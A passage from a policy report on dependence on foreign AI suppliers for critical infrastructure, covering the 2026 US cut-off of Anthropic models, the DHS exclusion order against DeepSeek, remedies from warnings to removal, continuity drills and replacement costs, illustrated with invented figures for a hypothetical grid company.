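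Storing the weights is also much easier than running the model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a single large hard disk. But Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more specialised chips. An operator that rented those chips from an American cloud company would again depend on a service that the US government might be able to stop. A smaller model that runs on the operator's own computers is a more dependable fallback, even if it is less capable.

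Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to keep their own copies of fallback model weights, because a government can close a download site as easily as a hosted service. In July the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. If it adopted them and its allies followed, a European operator could lose access to both new American and new Chinese models because of decisions made in Washington.

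### Dependence in national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the most advanced models matters to countries as well as individual companies, because it is becoming part of national cyber defence. Attackers already use such models, and defenders will increasingly need them to find and fix flaws at the same speed. Britain's NCSC reported in March 2026 that, within 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. One full attempt cost about £65.

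A cut-off would affect defenders more than attackers. Defenders in an allied country would obey the order and lose the model, while attackers could keep using open-weight models or pose as ordinary commercial customers. The country could then face attacks that use nearly the best models while its defenders lack access to the best ones.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries can afford to build only parts of a national alternative. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI.

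| National alternative | Cost, as Woodward and Rogoyski estimate it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model as good as the leaders' | More than $1 billion for a single large training run by 2027 | The cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 |
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips, and someone else has to release the models |
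| Adapting an open-weight model to national needs | Under $10 million per model | The model inherits the original's hidden flaws |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Provides judgement and skills, but no model |

Even expensive programmes leave a country dependent on others. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, yet it relies on American chips and had to accept limits on cooperation with China. One of its models, K2 Think, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the National Law Review. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws at least 25 times as much.

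Older AI capabilities quickly become cheap because the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, falling to an eighth after two years. A country can therefore afford last year's model, which is enough for sorting security alerts or reviewing code, and certainly for forecasting electricity demand.

The argument is stronger for security teams that face capable attackers than for the rest of an operator's work. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, still account for most successful break-ins. They think a country with little money almost certainly gains more protection today by fixing these failings than by training models. They also acknowledge generalising from a single shutdown.

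They recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight fallback. For the most advanced models, choosing different countries means using one American supplier and one Chinese, which would bring back all the problems of vetting. In June a second American supplier would have been enough, because the order covered two models from one company, but it would not help against a rule that covered every leading American developer.

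### A continuity test for Product A

A continuity test shows whether an operator can manage without a supplier. The operator blocks the supplier's service without warning its staff and measures how long they take to notice, how long they take to switch to the fallback, and how well the fallback performs.

Suppose Product A delivers its forecast of the next day's demand at 10:00 each morning, and the grid company must submit its schedule by noon. If the forecast doesn't arrive, the company falls back on its own formula, which starts from the previous week's demand. Average demand in the region is 2,000 MW, and the company holds 200 MW in reserve to cover forecasting errors. It runs one drill on a weekday and another on a Saturday, and measures the formula's accuracy on two years of past data. The results below are invented.

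| Measure | Weekday | Saturday | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the loss, counted from 10:00 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | No separate limit |
| Time to switch | 60 minutes | 130 minutes | No separate limit |
| Total | 75 minutes | 145 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Average error of the fallback | 80 MW | 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Largest error of the fallback | 300 MW, on a public holiday | 190 MW | 200 MW |

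The company fails on Saturday because nobody on duty has used the formula before. It could train the weekend staff, or run the formula automatically every morning so that switching takes only a few minutes. It could also check the connection every five minutes, day and night. A shutdown like the one in June, which reached Europe overnight at the start of a weekend, would then trigger an alarm hours before anyone needed the forecast.

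A formula that predicts demand by copying the previous week makes errors around holidays that an average would have hidden. If demand falls from 2,000 MW to 1,700 MW on a holiday, the formula still predicts 2,000 MW. A week later it copies the holiday and predicts 1,700 MW, which is too low. The company can correct both errors by using a recent Sunday to predict holidays and never copying from a holiday.

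The test also puts a price on a long cut-off. If Product A's average error is 40 MW, the fallback adds another 40 MW in every hour. Over 19 days that comes to

19 × 24 hours × 40 MW = 18,240 megawatt-hours

If each megawatt-hour of error costs €20, the company would lose about €365,000. It can compare this sum with the cost of a better fallback.

The drill should block everything that comes from the supplier and its cloud company, since the weather data for the fallback might arrive through the same cloud. The supplier might also replace the model instead of stopping it, much as Anthropic moved new sessions to Opus 4.8. Forecasts would keep arriving, so an alarm for missing data would not go off. The nightly rerun of past days, one of the controls on hosted models, would catch most such replacements within a day. The company should repeat its accuracy tests before it returns to a restored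 service.

### Do allied suppliers need the same vetting?

People who expect cut-offs between allies to be rare and short can cite what happened in June. The US government lifted the controls within three weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them and Washington a reason to keep foreign customers' trust. Rozenshtein observed at the time that both sides wanted a quick settlement, and that the government wanted one because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

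Critics reply that the alliance made no visible difference. The first letter covered every foreigner, and the first organisations to regain access were American. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that the United States would hurt its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary review process that President Trump ordered on 2 June.

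Satellite navigation is an older example of dependence on a foreign government. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as a sign that assurances between allies are never fully credible.

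One case can't show how often cut-offs will happen, but it does show that even a "short" one can far exceed the downtime normally allowed for a service. A service required to work 99.9% of the time can be down for just under nine hours a year, so a 19-day cut-off uses up 52 years of that allowance. An operator with no fallback could not accept even one such cut-off in a generation, whereas the grid company in the example could get through it for €365,000.

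The continuity test should be the same for every hosted model, whatever its supplier's nationality. The June order was not aimed at Europe, but European customers lost the models anyway. American customers lost them too, so even a domestic supplier would not have protected an operator. Shared interests do matter for other risks, such as sabotage. An American supplier is less likely than a Chinese one to receive an order to sabotage a European grid, so it is reasonable to examine the Chinese supplier's remote commands more strictly.

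A published procedure would strengthen the case for trusting allies. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department acted before the government could have set up the voluntary testing that the president had ordered ten days earlier. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation that would bind future administrations too. Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Even 30 days' notice would change the result for Product A, because the company could train its weekend staff before the forecasts stopped.

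## What should follow when a supplier is judged too risky?

In June 2026, the supplier's own government stopped the service. A customer's government can also end a service by ordering operators to stop using products from a supplier it judges too risky. Immediate removal is the strongest remedy, but authorities have also used milder ones.

### From a warning to removal

| Remedy | What the operator has to do | Example | Main weakness |
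|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Decide for itself | Germany's 2022 advice to replace Kaspersky | Operators can ignore it |
| Conditions | Keep the product within set limits | Britain's 35% cap on Huawei in January 2020 | Someone has to check compliance |
| Isolation | Block the supplier's connections | Lithuania's limit on remote control of solar and wind plants | Does nothing about behaviour already inside the product |
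| Ban on new purchases | Buy from someone else in future | US restrictions on new foreign-made drone models in December 2025 | Existing equipment stays in use |
| Phase-out | Replace the product by a deadline | Britain's removal of Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027 | The risk lasts until the deadline |
| Immediate removal | Stop using the product at once | The 2026 US order on DeepSeek | Leaves no time to test a replacement |

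Remedies lower in the table generally burden the operator more but don't always protect it better. For example, a ban on new purchases would leave the grid company's 400 battery controllers (Product C) connected to their manufacturer, while isolating them could block a hostile command the same day.

The remedy should depend on the specific risk found. If the problem is the data that the hosted forecaster (Product A) receives, the grid company can send less of it. If engineers find that a manufacturer can stop the batteries, the company should isolate them before deciding whether to replace them. If nobody will be able to test a supplier's next version, as Britain feared with Huawei, a ban on new purchases is enough and the installed equipment can stay. A confirmed backdoor in the maintenance assistant (Product B) would justify removing the assistant immediately, because the backdoor is already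 in the model's weights and there is no connection to cut.

A rough calculation can help an operator choose between a phase-out and immediate removal. Suppose the grid company replaces its controllers steadily over three years, so that on average half of them remain. A hostile command would cost €50 million if it reached all 400 and proportionally less if it reached fewer, and the chance of one is 1% a year. The expected loss during the phase-out is

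0.01 × 3 years × ½ × €50 million = €750,000

If replacing everything at once would cost an extra €1 million, the phase-out is the better choice. If a war raised the chance of an attack to 10% a year, the expected loss would be €7.5 million and the company should hurry. If isolation stopped nine out of ten commands, the expected loss would fall back to €750,000 even in wartime. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure that chance so precisely. Still, isolation that works can make a long phase-out acceptable, so an authority could give more time to operators that have tested theirs.

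### The US order against DeepSeek

The US government chose immediate removal for DeepSeek, acting under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress passed the act the year after the government ordered its agencies to stop using Kaspersky's software. The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that investigates technology suppliers and recommends orders against them.

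The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue these orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies (CISA, 2025). Each can adopt, change or decline the council's recommendation, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The law lets the supplier respond to the recommendation and challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

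The intelligence director issued the first public order, against the Swiss software company Acronis. It has no end date and took effect on 11 July 2025, but the director's office did not publish it until September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was even slower to publish its order against DeepSeek, Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. The notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October 2026. The signed order in its appendix gives 24 July as the original release date, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). However, CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered the exclusion in a letter of 26 June. The published order doesn't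 explain the difference, as EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) points out. The July date is safer to use because it is on the order itself.

The order requires civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They must also remove these products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Both requirements take effect immediately.

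According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the purchasing duty covers only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while the removal duty also covers other companies' products. The gap probably matters little, since an agency that bought a product built on DeepSeek would have to remove it at once. The scope of "developed using" is less clear. It would include a product like Product B if its original model came from DeepSeek. Read broadly, it might also include software that contains no DeepSeek model but that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help.

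The military and intelligence agencies have their own orders against DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the civilian order is broader because it also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek, and that the other two orders give no reasons.

Under the DHS order to remove DeepSeek products, a federal agency can ask for an exemption, a waiver of particular duties or more time. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the written request must include a justification, such as the effect on critical work, and any other steps the agency will take to reduce the risk. CISA decides whether to grant it. Until removal is complete, the order encourages but doesn't require agencies to monitor their network traffic, keep fuller logs, control what data leaves and flag unusual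 activity.

Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception, a window that closed on 22 September, counting from 24 July. The public could not read the order until four weeks later. The delay in publication was probably a bigger problem for companies than for agencies, which had received the order. A firm selling an assistant built on DeepSeek might have learned of the order too late to help its customer argue for an exception. Secrecy can be justified while an agency closes a connection that someone might exploit, but is harder to defend when the order also depends on outside companies checking their own products.

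The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that civilian contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products or used them in the contracted work. If they find any, they must report it within three business days. In 2017, federal agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky's software, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Orders Federal Government To Stop Using Kaspersky Software*. The DeepSeek order includes no separate search period, although a renamed model is much harder to find than an antivirus program.

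The order doesn't ban DeepSeek for private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). A private American grid company could therefore keep using a DeepSeek model unless a federal contract prevented it. The order covers infrastructure that civilian agencies run themselves, such as air traffic control, except for national security systems.

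### Do the reasons fit the remedy?

DHS wrote that DeepSeek presents "multiple threat vectors". The table separates DHS's reasons into those that concern only DeepSeek's online service and app and those that would also apply to weights an agency runs on its own computers.

| Reason in the order | DeepSeek's service or app | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Servers are in China, where the state can gain access to company systems | Applies | Does not apply |
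| Creating an account collects personal information and may track users | Applies | Does not apply, since no account is needed |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Applies | Does not apply if the computer cannot send data out |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Applies to the app | Does not apply |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Applies | Applies |
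| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Applies | Applies |

The last reason, from MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, applies to every developer's models to some degree. CyberScoop notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

The claim about malware is the most relevant to local weights, but the order supports it poorly. Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems* quotes the passage, which follows a statement about what the models "may contain" with security research on the iPhone app, but a flaw in an app is not evidence about the weights. CAISI's finding that older DeepSeek models were easy to hijack would have been better support, because CAISI tested weights it ran itself.

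Most of the stated reasons therefore justify blocking DeepSeek's service, which many agencies had already done. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reports that the Department of Agriculture blocked it in January 2025 and had recorded one attempt to use it by June. The Transportation Department also blocked it, after some initial trouble finding all the web addresses. These blocks stop prompts from reaching China but wouldn't detect a DeepSeek model inside another company's product.

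DHS could reply that a single rule is easier to enforce than one that depends on how each product is set up. A seller might describe a model as local when the software around it still sends data out, and an agency would have to inspect every version to rule this out. If few agencies use DeepSeek, a broad ban would also disrupt little government work. This is a reasonable case for banning DeepSeek from office computers, where replacements are plentiful. The case would be weaker for an operator that had built a locally run DeepSeek model into its work and tested it thoroughly.

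A complete ban can also hinder research. CAISI belongs to a civilian agency, so it would presumably need an exception to keep testing DeepSeek's models on its own computers. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, an earlier law removes the DeepSeek app from intelligence agencies' national security systems but allows exceptions for research and national security if the agencies reduce the risks.

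### The House committees' proposals

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China committees proposed banning all Chinese-developed models, not only DeepSeek's, from government systems and federal contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want to remove Chinese models from sensitive functions within critical infrastructure and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them.

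The infrastructure proposal would affect private operators the most, and its effect depends on which functions count as sensitive. Operating switches clearly should count, and summarising customers' calls probably shouldn't. Product B falls between them because it only gives advice, but a technician might act on it near a live line. A list of functions would be more useful to operators than a list of sectors, since every grid company also does routine office work.

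The proposals are recommendations and are not binding. In June 2025 lawmakers introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban DeepSeek on government devices and create a register of AI from adversary countries, with a process for removing systems from it. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, adds that federal agencies could not use the tools on the register. The committees were still asking for a general federal ban in November 2026, which indicates that no such ban was in force. A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2026* (2026), would change the rules of the council that recommended the DeepSeek order. Both bills concern the government's own technology, so neither would require a private grid company to remove anything. The website notice that the Trump administration is considering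 would apply to private companies but require only disclosure.

Some companies may act before any law requires it. Cursor, whose Composer 2 model was built on a Chinese one, told the committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops its own AI models, so Cursor may find the change easier than a company without that option.

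### What replacement has cost

The committees' main argument for acting early is the history of Huawei and ZTE in the United States. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, far less than the carriers' approved costs, and added about $3 billion only in December 2024.

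Even an expensive programme can leave gaps. *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a separate House investigation found Chinese telecom companies had kept footholds in American networks despite government crackdowns.

British ministers estimated in 2020 that removing Huawei from 5G would cost up to £2 billion and that their restrictions would delay the new networks by two to three years in total. In July 2024, Germany agreed with its operators on separate deadlines for different parts of the network.

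| Decision | What has to go | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, July 2020 | Huawei equipment in 5G networks | About seven and a half years |
| Germany, July 2024 | Huawei and ZTE components in the 5G core | About two and a half years |
| Germany, July 2024 | Their management software in the rest of the 5G network | About five and a half years |
| CSA2, proposed in January 2026 | High-risk suppliers' components in key parts of mobile networks | Up to 36 months |
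| Pentagon, March 2026 | Anthropic's AI products | 180 days |
| DHS, July 2026 | DeepSeek products in civilian agencies | None, unless CISA grants an exception |

EU member states have asked for more flexibility on CSA2's deadline. An operator that has just bought its radios loses much more from a fixed deadline than one that was about to replace them anyway.

Domestic suppliers can face the same kind of remedy. After designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Defense Department ordered commanders in an internal memo to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

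### Do these costs apply to AI models?

Replacing a model that runs on an operator's own computers avoids the largest costs of replacing telecom equipment, which come from manufacturing new radios and installing them on masts. The new model may also run on the same machines. DoorDash estimates that replacing a model inside a larger system takes up to six months, which is close to the Pentagon's 180 days. Neither figure comes from a control room, where testing would probably take longer.

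Most of the work in replacing a model is finding the old one, adapting the new one and testing the result. The grid company might need 24 weeks, or about five and a half months, to replace the base model in Product B: four weeks to choose another with the seller, eight to retrain and test it, and twelve to run it alongside the old one. An immediate ban would leave the company without the old model for that time, which would be tolerable for Product B because technicians could go back to searching the manuals themselves.

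Product C is much closer to the telecom case. The company probably could not replace the AI inside a controller without help from the manufacturer, which is the supplier it no longer trusts, so it would have to replace the whole controller. If each one cost €5,000 to buy and install, the total would be €2 million, and a crew that replaced two a day would need 200 working days. Delivery delays would add to that time.

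The committees' report warns that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost billions, according to Smalley, but its foreword says that replacing a model can take "months of work". These estimates could both be right, since a single company may need months while a whole economy could need years because many companies don't know which models they have. If so, spending on records of where models come from would reduce the cost of any later ban, and would be useful even without one.

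### Objections to bans

Opponents in the United States can argue that banning published weights restricts free speech. An appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the constitution protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Protection for weights is less certain, since people can't read them as they read code. Americans also have some right to receive foreign material. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

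A rule about what a grid company may connect to its equipment doesn't stop anyone from publishing, downloading or studying a model. Governments already set safety rules for software in control rooms, and they have even more freedom to choose what they buy themselves. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic on a broad reading of the 2018 act, although the decision might make contractors more cautious about publicising disputes with the department.

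That reply wouldn't justify a general ban on downloading Chinese weights. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, it relied on the app's collection of Americans' data. The same argument could support restrictions on DeepSeek's app, but not on weights that send no data back. The free-speech objection is therefore strong against bans on publishing or downloading weights, but weak against bans on particular uses in infrastructure.

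Higher prices are a more practical objection. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers pay for each request, Uren reports, though the committees didn't compare the cost of running models on private computers. How much this matters depends on the volume. Suppose each question to an assistant uses 10,000 tokens, and the price rises from $0.30 to $9 per million tokens:

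| User | Questions a day | Yearly cost at $0.30 | Yearly cost at $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid company's technicians | 200 | $219 | $6,570 |
| A customer service assistant as busy as Airbnb's | 80,000 | $87,600 | $2,628,000 |

The increase would be negligible for the grid company, and retesting the assistant would cost far more. Price is therefore a poor reason to keep a risky model in a control room, though it is a good reason not to extend the ban to every business. The committees add that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support, so today's prices may not last. This prediction matters less to a company that has already downloaded the weights under a licence that lets it keep using them.

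A ban also leaves operators with fewer suppliers. The committees found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones on price and performance. They propose a national programme to build one, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. European operators using an American model would still depend on a foreign developer.

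Supporters of bans can reply that continuing to buy from the cheapest supplier also reduces competition, because alternatives may never find enough customers. A ban announced well in advance would give other developers a reason to invest, which supports a phase-out rather than immediate removal. An authority could also let operators keep the old weights in offline storage for emergencies. This would be reasonable for Product B but not for a model that operates equipment.

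The hardest objection to answer is that there is little public evidence of harm. In early 2025 Josh Gottheimer, a member of the House intelligence committee, spoke of "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). More than a year later, the public order reported no confirmed breach, according to EconoTimes. Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect.

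The committees describe an actual attack, in which someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack is a reason for banks to improve their defences, but removing Chinese models from their own systems would not have stopped it, because the attacker was the one using DeepSeek.

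Defenders of early action can reasonably reply that the committees' report has a classified annex, so the public may not know all the evidence, but outsiders can't weigh secret evidence. They can also argue that proof of a backdoor might come only after someone had used it, though this applies to models from every country.

An authority should therefore need stronger evidence for remedies that are more expensive or harder for operators to reverse. Blocking remote commands to Product C is cheap and reversible, so proof that the manufacturer can send them should be enough. Making operators discard thousands of working controllers would require more, such as evidence that isolation had failed or that the manufacturer had misused its access. If an authority relies on secret intelligence for such an order, it could at least publish which products and functions the finding covers and let an independent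 judge or reviewer examine the intelligence.
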